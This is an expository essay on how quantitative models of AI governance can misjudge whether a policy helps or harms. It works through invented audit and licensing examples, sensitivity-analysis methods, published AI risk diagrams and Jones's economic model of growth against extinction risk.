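# When quantitative AI governance models cannot say whether a policy helps or harms

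## What these models calculate and what it means for a recommendation to be fragile

Modellers use quantitative models of AI governance to estimate what a policy would do before anyone adopts it. The policy might be a law requiring audits, a temporary halt to training large systems, or a research grant. Modellers usually calculate the probability of a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Some instead calculate total welfare, which includes the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. They do this for each policy and for the case in which nobody acts, then rank the options.

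The practice comes from older fields. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke the failure of a nuclear plant into smaller events, gave each one a probability and combined them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) use that study as a precedent for AI but doubt that its methods will carry over without much adaptation. Nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose AI system can fail, as engineers can for a reactor.

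### Inputs, outputs and the main kinds of model

A governance model needs probabilities, for instance the chance that an advanced system escapes its developer's control. It needs assumptions about responses, such as how many companies would obey a new rule and how many would move abroad. It also needs values, since somebody has to decide how bad a catastrophe is compared with, say, a ten-year delay in medical progress. For a policy *d* and possible outcomes *x*, most of these models then compute an expected value:

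EV(*d*) = sum over all *x* of P(*x* given *d*) × V(*x*)

P is the probability of an outcome under the policy, and V is the value of that outcome. The policy with the highest expected value ranks first.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents ASI-PATH, an early model of this family. It is a diagram of how an AI much more intelligent than people could cause a global disaster. Six conditions must all hold, including that somebody builds a system able to improve itself, that containment fails, and that attempts to give the system safe goals fail. Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions, each estimated given the ones before it, would give the overall risk. Policies such as review boards for dangerous research appear in the diagram as decision nodes, which represent choices people make. Barrett and Baum left the probabilities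 blank because they thought many of them were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

Their decision nodes belong to the *influence diagram*, which *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (2013) defines as a belief network with decision nodes and a value node added. A belief network, or Bayesian network, is a set of uncertain quantities joined by arrows that show which depends on which. In economic optimisation models, a single planner usually chooses a path over time, such as a speed of AI adoption, to maximise welfare from growth given some risk of disaster. In game-theoretic models, each developer or state instead does what suits it best given what the others do, and the modeller compares the equilibrium (a set of choices that no party would gain by abandoning alone) with and without the policy. Cost-effectiveness models, which grant-makers use, divide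 the expected benefit of a project by its cost.

These kinds of model treat the response to a policy differently. In an influence diagram, the modeller has to enter the response as a probability. In a game, the response is derived from assumed payoffs. A model with one planner may contain no response, since it includes nobody else who could respond.

### Size, order and sign

A small example with invented numbers shows how a recommendation can go wrong. Suppose a country is considering compulsory audits of advanced AI systems. Without them the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent. Audits make developers more careful, and if all the work stayed in the country the probability would fall to 6 percent. But some of the work moves to places without audits, where the developers are careless and the figure is 20 percent. Let *s* be the share that moves, and let the overall probability be the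 average of the two figures, weighted by where the work happens:

P(audits) = 6(1 − *s*) + 20*s* = 6 + 14*s* percent

The country could instead pay for safety research, which brings the probability down to 8 percent and drives nobody away.

| Share that moves | Risk with audits | Risk with research fund | Risk with neither | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7% | 8% | 10% | audits, fund, neither |
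| 10% | 7.4% | 8% | 10% | audits, fund, neither |
| 20% | 8.8% | 8% | 10% | fund, audits, neither |
| 40% | 11.6% | 8% | 10% | fund, neither, audits |

Raising the share from 5 to 10 percent changes only the size of the effect. Audits remove 2.6 points of risk instead of 3.3, and they are still the right choice. At 20 percent, the ranking of the two policies changes. Audits still make the country safer than doing nothing, but the fund would reduce risk by 0.8 points more. At 40 percent, the *sign of the effect* changes, and audits raise the probability of catastrophe by 1.6 points.

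Only a mistake about sign makes acting worse than doing nothing, because it creates a danger that inaction would have avoided. A mistake about size or order wastes part of the benefit. Diligence tends to make a mistake about sign worse, since a government that believes in its policy will usually want more of it.

The sign of a policy's estimated effect depends on which quantity the model measures. Suppose audits also delay useful medicines, and society considers the delay as bad as one extra point of catastrophe risk. If a quarter of the work moves, audits lower the probability of catastrophe by half a point but still leave society worse off. Two modellers who agree on all these facts could therefore report opposite signs if one measures catastrophe risk and the other measures welfare.

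The *break-even value* of an uncertain parameter is the value at which two policies do equally well. In the example, audits and inaction tie when 6 + 14*s* = 10, or when about 29 percent of AI development moves abroad. Audits and the research fund tie at about 14 percent. Break-even values are useful because it is easier to judge whether *s* is above or below 29 percent than to estimate *s* itself. However, they depend on the model's other parameters. If careless developers abroad ran a 30 percent risk instead of 20, audits and inaction would tie at about 17 percent.

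*Sign uncertainty* is uncertainty wide enough to include both a helpful and a harmful net effect. Experts whose estimates of the share that moves range from 10 to 40 percent have sign uncertainty about audits. A model of expected value can still produce a recommendation, because the formula here is linear and needs only the average of their estimates. If the average is 25 percent, the risk with audits is 9.5 percent and the model recommends them. If the average is 32 percent, the risk is about 10.5 percent and the model recommends against them. This change in the recommendation is a *reversal*, and it took a shift of only seven points in a number on which the experts differ by thirty. A recommendation is fragile when a change that informed people would consider minor would reverse it. Fragility depends on how far the best estimate is from the break-even value, compared with how far off the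 estimate could easily be.

Tests of robustness do not always check whether a recommended policy would do better than no policy. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, tests a scoring rule that multiplies three hand-coded numbers for each candidate policy: salience, implementation and risk reduction. Random noise of up to 0.10 on every input left the top policy unchanged in 98.5 percent of trials, and noise of up to 0.20 left it unchanged in 89.1 percent. The choice was fragile in only two sets of policies, on election deepfakes and on the response to AI incidents, where two candidates scored almost the same. This is a good result for the ranking, since a wrong choice matters least when candidates are nearly tied. But a policy can rank first among the candidates at every level of noise and still do worse than no policy.

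The same reservation applies to a suggestion by Jackson and colleagues, who expect the field to rely on several imperfect models at once. They find it encouraging when models that give different estimates of the damage still rank interventions in the same order. This seems right for dividing up a safety budget, but the ranking can show whether an intervention helps or harms only if doing nothing is one of the options.

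### Wrong numbers and missing arrows

*Parametric uncertainty* is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose structure the modeller takes as given, such as whether 10 or 40 percent of AI development would leave a country that required audits. *Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about which variables, causal links and mathematical forms the model should contain, such as whether a model of audits should include relocation.

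Leaving a causal path out of a model can completely hide a policy's harm. If a modeller leaves relocation out of the example, she gets a risk of 6 percent. She can then vary the effectiveness of audits from perfect to useless, but no setting makes them harmful, because the model has no path from audits to greater danger. She ruled out harm when she drew the arrows, and varying only the numbers will not reveal this. Jackson and colleagues observe that modellers make such structural choices before any estimate and find them hard to revisit, and that there is no consensus on which type of diagram suits which type of AI risk.

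Adding structure to a model can also make a policy look better. Suppose that developers abroad copy the audit methods and their risk falls from 20 to 12 percent. The formula becomes 6 + 6*s*, and audits now do harm only if more than two thirds of the work moves. The first added pathway made the policy look dangerous, and a modeller who stops there will report a reversal that this second pathway would largely have undone.

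Relocation and copying are both *second-order effects*, meaning effects that a policy has through how others respond to it. For example, an AI company might move its training runs abroad to escape an audit. Barrett and Baum also mention that technology that enhanced human abilities might help people keep up with AI, but the enhanced people might also build unsafe AI.

Effects of this kind are easy to overlook. *GPS-Bench* also tested whether a language model could name the parties affected by four policies, including a licence for frontier models (the most capable systems of the day). The model named 19 of the 30 parties on a list it had not seen. It reliably named those most directly affected but missed more of those affected indirectly. The test is small and the list is a matter of judgement, but the problem in the audit example also began with indirect effects.

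### Why AI governance is exposed

AI governance modellers can measure very little of what they need. Jackson and colleagues sort the available evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgement, and find all three inadequate. A benchmark test can show that an AI system is able to write malicious software, but not how often people would use it to do so or what would happen if they did. Records of cyberattacks seldom include what part AI played. Modellers therefore use expert judgement to fill the gaps, but few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and even they struggle to give informed estimates without data.

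No one can check these models against past events the way an insurer can check a flood model against decades of floods, because the catastrophes in AI models have not happened and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are this poor, small changes in assumptions can produce large differences in results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks. Seven show current AI raising the total risk, but the paper recommends against using the exact figures for decisions yet. Cybersecurity is one of the better-documented areas, and there are less data for modeling a loss of control over AI.

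Most current models also treat their parameters as independent. This is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. If an attack has two steps and each succeeds half the time, the attack has a 25 percent chance of success if the steps are independent and a 50 percent chance if they are perfectly correlated. To account for correlations between pairs of parameters in a model with ten parameters, someone would have to estimate 45 of them.

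A policy's effect also depends on how the people it targets respond. Companies, unlike reactor valves, can change their behaviour when safety rules change. The working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that regulated companies will shift activities to other jurisdictions, pass risks on to their customers, or redesign products to fit a lighter legal category, so that harm moves instead of disappearing. A rule does damage on balance only if the displaced harm exceeds the harm prevented, and the paper's conceptual argument cannot show how often that happens. It does establish that a model without these responses omits something that could change whether a policy helps or harms. Many models are poorly equipped to include them. Most describe a single moment, and a standard Bayesian network cannot represent a loop in which regulation changes behaviour and the new behaviour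 changes regulation.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, call the resulting position *deep uncertainty*, meaning that the parties do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the values. They add that waiting for better evidence may not help, because by the time anyone understands an AI system's effects on the world, it may be too late to intervene. Some philosophers go further and ask whether people are clueless about the overall consequences of their acts.

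In late 2026 the uncertain numbers are relevant to actual legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. One would require a licence before release, and another would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A fourth bill, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would halt the development of advanced systems until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place.

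Much of the disagreement over these measures concerns second-order effects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for audits and a slower pace but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. The first reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. Supporters of a halt fear that capabilities will advance faster than the means of managing them. In terms of the audit example, the two sides disagree about whether rival states' response to a policy that nobody has yet tried would be above or below the break-even value.

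## A licensing decision in an influence diagram

A small influence diagram shows how rivals' responses can reverse a recommendation. The example and its numbers are invented. A government is considering whether to require a licence to train the most capable AI systems. The leading developer would need the licence and takes some care over safety. A rival beyond the government's reach takes much less care and may overtake the leader. For simplicity, the government's only goal is to minimise the probability of a catastrophe.

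### The diagram and its numbers

The diagram has a decision node for the government's licensing choice, a value node that depends only on whether a catastrophe happens, and two chance nodes, which represent uncertain events. One chance node is for which developer is ahead when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the other is for whether the catastrophe happens. An arrow runs from the decision node to the catastrophe node because licensing makes the leader more careful. Another runs from the developer node to the catastrophe node because the rival is more dangerous. Each chance node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of the things that affect it.

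| | Without licensing | With licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the careless rival is ahead | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Risk of catastrophe if the leader is ahead | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Risk of catastrophe if the rival is ahead | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total risk of catastrophe | 0.22 | 0.148 |

The total is the average of the two developers' risks, weighted by how likely each is to be ahead:

Without licensing: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.22

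With licensing: 0.90 × 0.12 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.148

Licensing removes 7.2 percentage points of risk, about a third of the total. On these numbers the government should clearly adopt it.

### The missing arrow

The diagram has no arrow from the licence to the node for who is ahead, so the table has 0.10 in both columns. By leaving the arrow out, the modeller has assumed that licensing has no effect on the race between the two developers, which is a much stronger claim than any of the numbers.

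As in the audit example without relocation, omitting the arrow also guarantees a favourable result. Let *r* be the chance that the rival is ahead and *q* the leader's risk under licensing. Without the arrow, *r* is the same whatever the government does, so licensing reduces risk by (1 − *r*)(0.20 − *q*). This is positive whenever licensing makes the leader any safer and the leader has some chance of staying ahead. The formula doesn't include the rival's risk, so the result doesn't address the objection that licensing would help the rival.

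*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) illustrates the problem with a dispute about a rocket. Alice has aimed it directly at the Moon, and Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test Bob's argument, however accurately it describes the rocket. A model's results count for or against an argument only if the model includes the feature the argument depends on.

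Suppose, then, that the modeller adds the arrow. Under licensing the leader has to run tests and wait for approval, and the rival does not, so *r* may rise above 0.10. The total risk with licensing becomes:

0.12(1 − *r*) + 0.40*r* = 0.12 + 0.28*r*

The risk without licensing is still 0.22. The two risks are equal when *r* = 0.10 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.357, so licensing does harm only if it more than triples the rival's chance of being ahead. This break-even value depends on how much licensing reduces the leader's risk. If licensing cuts that risk only to 0.16, the total is 0.16 + 0.24*r* and the break-even value falls to 0.25. If *r* is above 0.55, licensing does harm even if it cuts the leader's risk to zero, because the rival alone then contributes more than 0.22.

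An arrow in a Bayesian network may mean only that learning about one quantity changes the estimate of another. That is enough for forecasting but not for comparing policies. If countries with licensing happen to have strong foreign rivals, a licence is evidence of a strong rival without being the cause of one. The government needs to know how *r* would change if it introduced a licence, and it cannot learn that from past associations without further assumptions.

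### Why there is one break-even value

In this example, the sign of the effect changes once as *r* rises. This is a general property of influence diagrams. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2012) uses it to find the range over which a strategy remains best. For a fixed strategy, expected value is a sum over all the ways events could turn out. Each term is the product of one probability from each node's table and the value of the outcome. Any given probability appears at most once in each term, so the sum contains no squares or higher powers of it. If everything else stays constant, the graph of expected value against that probability is a straight line.

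Two straight lines cross at most once, unless they are the same line. So if licensing helps at *r* = 0.10 and at *r* = 0.30, it helps everywhere in between. With more than two strategies, any strategy that is ever best is best over a single unbroken range. Bhattacharjya and Shachter call the range for the current best strategy its *admissible interval*. In their example, a woman decides whether to buy a weather report and then whether to carry an umbrella. She thinks the chance of sunshine is 0.6, and her best strategy is to buy the report and follow it. This remains best for any chance from 0.44 to 0.84. Outside that interval, she is sure enough of the weather to decide without paying for the report.

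The probabilities in a distribution must add up to 1, so a modeller who changes one of them must change others. When only two developers could be ahead, any probability the rival gains is lost by the leader. Suppose instead that the leader is ahead with probability 0.60, a careful competitor with 0.30 and the careless rival with 0.10. If the modeller raises the rival's figure to 0.40, she has to divide the remaining 0.60 between the other two. The usual rule, which *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013) adopts, is to keep them in proportion, which gives 0.40 and 0.20. She could also take the whole increase from the leader. The graph is a straight line under either rule, but its slope can differ, and then so does the break-even value. A modeller who reports a break-even value for one probability should therefore state how she adjusted the others.

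The result also has limits. Suppose the government wants to know the risk of catastrophe given that an early accident has occurred. This probability is a quotient of two linear functions of the parameter, and its graph is usually a curve. If the policy also affects how likely the accident is, the curves for two policies can cross twice. Curves also appear when the same parameter enters a product more than once. *Sensitivity analysis beyond linearity* (2019) proves that the graph for such models is in general that of a polynomial.

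The strictness of a licence is a parameter that produces a curve. Suppose that strictness runs from 0, which is no licence, to 1, and that full strictness would cut the leader's risk from 0.20 to 0.10 but raise the rival's chance from 0.10 to 0.40. If both change steadily as the licence gets stricter, the total risk at strictness *s* is:

0.22 − 0.03*s*(1 − *s*)

A half-strict licence lowers the risk from 0.22 to 0.2125, but a fully strict licence leaves it at 0.22. A government that tested only the fully strict licence would conclude that licensing was useless, and one that tested only the half-strict licence might conclude that a stricter one would be better. The straight-line result covers changes to a single probability in the diagram, but not a policy setting that changes several at once.

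### Changing one number at a time

*One-way sensitivity analysis*, by far the most common method, varies one parameter and holds the others at their best estimates. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of research on investments that a firm can delay or abandon, most non-specialists think this method is all there is to sensitivity analysis. They often present the results in a *tornado diagram*, where horizontal bars, ordered with the longest on top, show how far each input moves the output.

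Suppose the government's best estimates are that licensing would raise the rival's chance to 0.20 and cut the leader's risk to 0.12. The total is then 0.176, which is below 0.22. An analyst asks what would happen if the rival's chance were 0.35. The total rises to 0.218, so licensing still helps, but barely. She then returns the rival's chance to 0.20 and supposes that licensing cuts the leader's risk only to 0.16. The total is 0.208, so licensing helps here too. She reports that the recommendation holds under a pessimistic value of either number. But if both pessimistic values are correct, the total is 0.244 and licensing does harm.

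She could not have seen from admissible intervals that licensing might make things worse. With the leader's risk at 0.12, licensing is better for any *r* below 0.357. With *r* at 0.20, it is better for any leader's risk below 0.175. If *r* is 0.35 and the leader's risk is 0.16, both values are inside their intervals, but licensing still makes things worse. Each interval is correct only while the other number stays at its best estimate.

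*Two-way sensitivity analysis* varies both numbers together. The table shows the total risk with licensing, in bold where it exceeds the 0.22 risk without licensing.

| Leader's risk under licensing | *r* = 0.10 | *r* = 0.20 | *r* = 0.35 | *r* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.112 | 0.144 | 0.192 | **0.240** |
| 0.12 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.218 | **0.260** |
| 0.16 | 0.184 | 0.208 | **0.244** | **0.280** |

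The break-even point is now a curve, *q* = (0.22 − 0.40*r*) ÷ (1 − *r*), rather than a single value, with helpful combinations of *q* and *r* on one side and harmful ones on the other. For two parameters, this curve is the most useful thing a modeller can show a government, because people who disagree about either number can each see whether their own estimates imply that the policy helps or harms.

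A larger model would need a table like this for every pair of parameters, and a reversal may need three or four changes at once. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to show how much a one-at-a-time analysis leaves out. All possible combinations of three inputs form a cube, with the best estimates at the centre. Moving one input at a time to its limit reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tested are inside a sphere that just touches the faces. This sphere fills about half of the cube, and the rest goes unexplored. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills a quarter of one percent of the space. With six, the number of top-level conditions in Barrett and Baum's pathway model, it would fill about 8 percent.

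The share of unexplored space does not by itself measure how wrong an analysis will be. Saltelli and colleagues make an exception for models known to be linear, since a modeller can then work out the corners from the faces. The licensing example is close to this exception. Raising *r* alone adds 4.2 points of risk, and raising the leader's risk alone adds 3.2. Their sum, 7.4 points, exceeds the margin of 4.4 points, so adding them would have shown the analyst that the two changes together could reverse the recommendation. The true combined effect is slightly smaller, 6.8 points, because the leader's carelessness matters less when the leader is less often ahead. The analyst missed the reversal because she compared each change with the margin separately. The reversal did not come from an interaction between the two numbers, which is what critics of one-way analysis usually worry about.

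In other diagrams, interactions matter a great deal. If the risk is a product of six probabilities, doubling any one of them doubles the risk, but doubling all six multiplies it by 64. Adding up the six separate increases would give only seven times the original risk.

Saltelli and colleagues also consider why modellers keep to one-way analysis. Some don't know the alternatives. Others trust their best estimates and don't want to move far from them, or like being able to attribute each change in the result to a single cause. Varying all the inputs together also makes a model more likely to crash. Finally, an honest treatment of all the uncertainty may produce a cost-benefit analysis in which large losses are as possible as large gains, and whoever commissioned it may not want to hear this.

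### Global sensitivity analysis

*Uncertainty analysis* measures how uncertain a model's result is, and *sensitivity analysis* divides that uncertainty among the inputs. A *global* sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together, over their whole ranges. Saltelli and colleagues complain that modellers often confuse uncertainty analysis with sensitivity analysis. The distinction matters when it is unclear whether a policy helps or harms.

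An uncertainty analysis of licensing needs a probability distribution for each input. Suppose that *r* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.60, and that the leader's risk is equally likely to be 0.08, 0.12 or 0.16, independently of *r*. The averages are 0.35 and 0.12, and the expected risk with licensing is 0.218, which is 0.2 percentage points lower than without it. The possible effects of licensing range from a 10.8-point reduction in risk to an 8.4-point increase.

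The chance that it helps at all depends on how often *r* is below the break-even value:

| Leader's risk under licensing | Break-even value of *r* | Chance that *r* is below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.438 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 0.357 | 51% |
| 0.16 | 0.250 | 30% |

The last column averages just under 50 percent. A government that maximises expected value would adopt a licence that is about as likely to do harm as good.

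The small expected gain is also fragile. If the upper limit for *r* were 0.62 instead of 0.60, the expected risk would be 0.2208 and the recommendation would reverse. No expert could claim to tell these two limits apart. The assumption of independence matters too, because a licence strict enough to make the leader very safe would probably slow it down more. Suppose *r* averages 0.45 when the leader's risk is 0.08, 0.35 when it is 0.12, and 0.25 when it is 0.16. The averages are unchanged, but the expected risk is now 0.2207 and licensing does slightly more harm than good.

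A narrower range has the opposite effect. With *r* between 0.10 and 0.35, the expected gain is 3.7 points and the chance of helping is 87 percent. Saltelli and colleagues mention the suspicion that modellers adjust the uncertainty in their inputs until the output looks acceptable, and recommend checking for this when a model is meant to guide policy. In the licensing example, the upper limit on *r* is the first assumption to check. A government unwilling to settle on one distribution could use a set of them (imprecise probabilities) or compare the options by their regret.

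The best-known global measures are *Sobol indices*, which divide up the variance of the output. The first-order index for an input *X* and an output *Y* is:

S = Var(E(*Y* given *X*)) ÷ Var(*Y*)

To calculate the index, the modeller fixes *X* at some value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for every value of *X*. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance of the output. It is the share of the variance that she could expect to eliminate by learning *X*. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses the index to find which factors matter most in a Bayesian network of public attitudes to regulation.

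For the risk with licensing, the Sobol index is about 0.78 for *r* and 0.21 for the leader's risk, and the remaining 0.01 comes from their interaction. Most of the government's uncertainty is therefore about the rival, but the indices are not enough to decide whether to adopt the licence. They are based on variance, which measures how far results are from their average and stays the same if every result rises or falls by the same amount. If the leader's risk without licensing were 0.30 instead of 0.20, the total without licensing would be 0.31, and licensing would help in every case, since the worst total with licensing is 0.304. The indices would still be 0.78 and 0.21, even though the chance that licensing does harm would have fallen from 50 percent to zero.

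The *value of information* is a better way to find out which uncertainties matter for the choice. Bhattacharjya and Shachter define it as the most that a decision maker should pay to observe an uncertain quantity before deciding. Points of risk are a simpler unit here. If the government could learn how much licensing would help the rival, it would adopt the licence only when *r* was below 0.357, and its expected risk would fall from 0.218 to about 0.201, so this information is worth about 1.7 points. Learning the leader's risk would be worth 0.8 points. If the leader's risk without licensing were 0.30, both figures would be zero, because learning either quantity could not change the government's decision.

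Most work on global methods for Bayesian networks is about calculating the indices. *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2021) uses the structure of a network to compute Sobol indices that would otherwise need millions of computationally intensive samples, and its method allows for correlated inputs. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) adds each uncertain number in the probability tables to the network as another variable, then applies Sobol's method. On benchmark networks, some built from expert judgement and some learned from data, the resulting indices could differ significantly from those of a one-at-a-time analysis.

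These methods are worth using on AI governance models, but a modeller has to choose the output carefully. Applying them to the risk under one policy shows what makes that risk uncertain. To compare two policies, she should apply them to the difference between the two risks and report how often that difference is positive. Even then, the analysis covers only the arrows in her diagram. In the version without an arrow from the licence to the race, a global analysis would have found a zero chance of harm.

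### Published diagrams of AI risk

Barrett and Baum report no sensitivity analysis because they left their probabilities blank, but they acknowledge that the relationships they drew are illustrative and that a policy can influence parts of the model to which no arrow runs. Missing arrows are a serious limitation in their model, which is a fault tree in which conditions combine through AND and OR gates to produce a catastrophe. In a tree with only these gates, making one condition less likely can never raise the overall risk. A policy that does so can therefore cause harm in the model only if a second arrow connects it to another condition that it makes more likely.

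They give the example of the date at which someone first builds a self-improving AI, which affects two of the six conditions in opposite directions. An earlier system might improve more slowly and be easier to contain, but its designers would have had less time to learn how to give it safe goals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that failed containment and unsafe goals each have a probability of 0.5, and that a later date raises the probability of failed containment to 0.7. The later date then lowers the overall risk only if the probability of unsafe goals falls below about 0.36. If the modeller drew an arrow from the date to only one of these conditions, the diagram would show delay as always raising the risk or always lowering it, depending on which condition the arrow pointed to.

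Barrett and Baum also represent structural uncertainty inside the diagram. At two points they did not know whether several safety measures all had to fail for the AI's goals to be unsafe, or whether one failure was enough. They drew gates marked "AND/OR?" and suggested that a modeller could assign a probability to each version. The choice of gate can affect the result far more than the probabilities of individual failures. If the four measures joined by one of these gates each failed independently with a probability of 0.3, the chance of overall failure would be under 1 percent with an AND gate and 76 percent with an OR gate. However, an uncertain gate represents only a doubt that the modeller already has, so the diagram may still lack an arrow that nobody has thought of.

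The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project is a larger attempt to map disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a diagram based on a literature review and discussions with experts, and software that can accept probabilities for the diagram's parts. The project separates disagreement about structure from disagreement about numbers. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that asking experts when human-level AI will arrive is unhelpful if they understand the term differently or reject it. So before asking anyone for a probability, the project asked people to sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices.

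*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a later model from the project that does contain numbers. It starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the risk from power-seeking AI into six propositions and multiplied their probabilities. Several reviewers of his report gave their own estimates, which implied overall risks that varied enormously, with a median of about 9 percent. The modellers fitted a distribution to the answers on each proposition and carried all six distributions through to the result. In one version of the output, about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17 percent and one in twenty above 27 percent. In Saltelli and colleagues' terms, this is an uncertainty analysis, and it varies all the inputs together. The modellers doubt that anyone could defend an expected utility based on an average of such different opinions.

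A few reviewers have no result in the table because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's division of the problem. The fitted distribution therefore leaves out the people with the deepest objections and describes disagreement among those who broadly accepted the structure. Several participants in a later workshop proposed splitting the third proposition, on the difficulty of making AI safe, into two. They also warned that a focus on power-seeking systems leaves out catastrophes that arise from rapid social or technological change without any such system.

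These estimates differ on how large the danger is, but people who disagree widely about that can still agree on whether a policy helps. If every risk of catastrophe in the licensing example were a tenth of the figure in the first table, the risk without licensing would be 0.022, the risk with licensing would be 0.012 + 0.028*r*, and the break-even value of *r* would still be 0.357. Dividing all the risks by the same number doesn't change whether licensing helps or harms. The government needs to know how much more careless the rival is than the leader, how much licensing would improve the leader, and how much it would help the rival. Estimates of total risk contain little information about any of these.

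MTAIR's modellers also tried to allow for what their diagram leaves out. Dashed arrows mark considerations that users should bear in mind but that the calculation ignores. The modellers also proposed including "meta-uncertainties", such as doubts about the model's structure and the possibility of unknown unknowns, which could reduce confidence in the model's conclusions. This is sensible when estimating risk, because a doubtful model should count for less, but it is less helpful for judging whether a policy helps or harms. If a government gives the first licensing diagram half weight and assumes no effect otherwise, the estimated benefit falls from 7.2 points to 3.6, and even a heavier discount could only reduce it to zero, not make it negative.

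To allow for a harm, the modeller has to think of a rival diagram that contains the missing arrow and give it some weight. Suppose that in this second diagram licensing raises *r* to 0.50, so that the total risk is 0.26. Licensing is then the better choice unless the government gives the second diagram more than about 64 percent of the weight. People who disagree about which diagram is right can at least debate how much weight each should get.

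## Economic models of whether to adopt AI quickly, slowly or not at all

In the licensing example, the government considered only the probability of catastrophe and ignored the benefits of AI. Economists who model AI adoption include those benefits, so the planner in their models accepts some danger if the economic growth is worth it. These models have few parameters, so one can calculate the exact parameter values at which the recommendation changes.

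### Growth and the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when a society should keep using an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024. In the simple version of the model, society runs the AI for *T* years and then shuts it down for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate *g*, and extinction has a hazard of δ per year:

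Consumption: *c* = *c*₀ × exp(*gT*)

Probability of survival: exp(−δ*T*)

Danger that builds up over time in this way is called a *state hazard*. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. The planner chooses *T* to maximise exp(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*), where *u*(*c*) is the welfare from a year of life at consumption *c*, and death counts as zero. Population size and the discount rate only scale the whole expression, so they don't affect the best *T*.

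Suppose society runs the AI for slightly longer. It loses a share δ of the welfare it would have had by surviving, which is δ*u*(*c*). It gains a share *g* of its consumption, worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. It should stop when the loss equals the gain, which gives Jones's stopping condition:

*v*(*c*) = *g* ÷ δ, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*))

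The quantity *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because standard estimates value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year.

Jones sets *g* at 10 percent, five times the normal US rate, as a deliberately favorable assumption about AI. He starts with log utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The value of a year of life then rises slowly as people get richer, from 6 to 6 + *gT*. Substituting this into the stopping condition gives *T* = 1/δ − 6/*g*, or 1/δ − 60 when *g* is 10 percent. Jones reports the results for δ of 1 and 2 percent, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

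| Extinction risk per year of use (δ) | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 1.2 million | 50% |
| 1% | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 2% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

If δ is 1 percent, society should use the AI for forty years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, but if δ is 2 percent, it should never switch the AI on. The break-even δ, at which *T* reaches zero, is *g* ÷ 6, or about 1.67 percent. Jones calls his values for δ "completely made up" and thinks the plausible range surely includes both 1 and 2 percent. The value of life matters as much. If a year of life were worth ten years of consumption instead of six, the break-even δ would be exactly 1 percent, and the forty years of use would fall to zero.

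Oddly, the table also implies that society should take more total risk when the AI is safer per year, because society would run it for so much longer.

The recommended time shrinks gradually as δ approaches 1.67 percent, so a small mistake near the break-even value reduces welfare only slightly. Confusing 1 percent with 2 percent is much worse. A society that runs the AI for 40 years when the true risk is 2 percent has a 55 percent chance of extinction, and its expected welfare is 25 percent lower than if it had never started. A society that never starts when the true risk is 1 percent forgoes a gain of 12 percent. If the planner thinks the two values are equally likely and must choose *T* in advance, her best choice is about seven and a half years, with an 11 percent chance of extinction. If she thinks the probability that the risk is 2 percent is more than two thirds, she should not start.

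### Risk aversion

Under log utility, welfare has no upper limit. Many economists assume instead that extra consumption loses its value faster than log utility implies. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how fast. Log utility is the case γ = 1, and welfare has a ceiling for any γ above 1. With γ = 2 and today's consumption as the unit, a year of life at consumption *c* is worth 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and would approach only 7 as consumption grew without limit.

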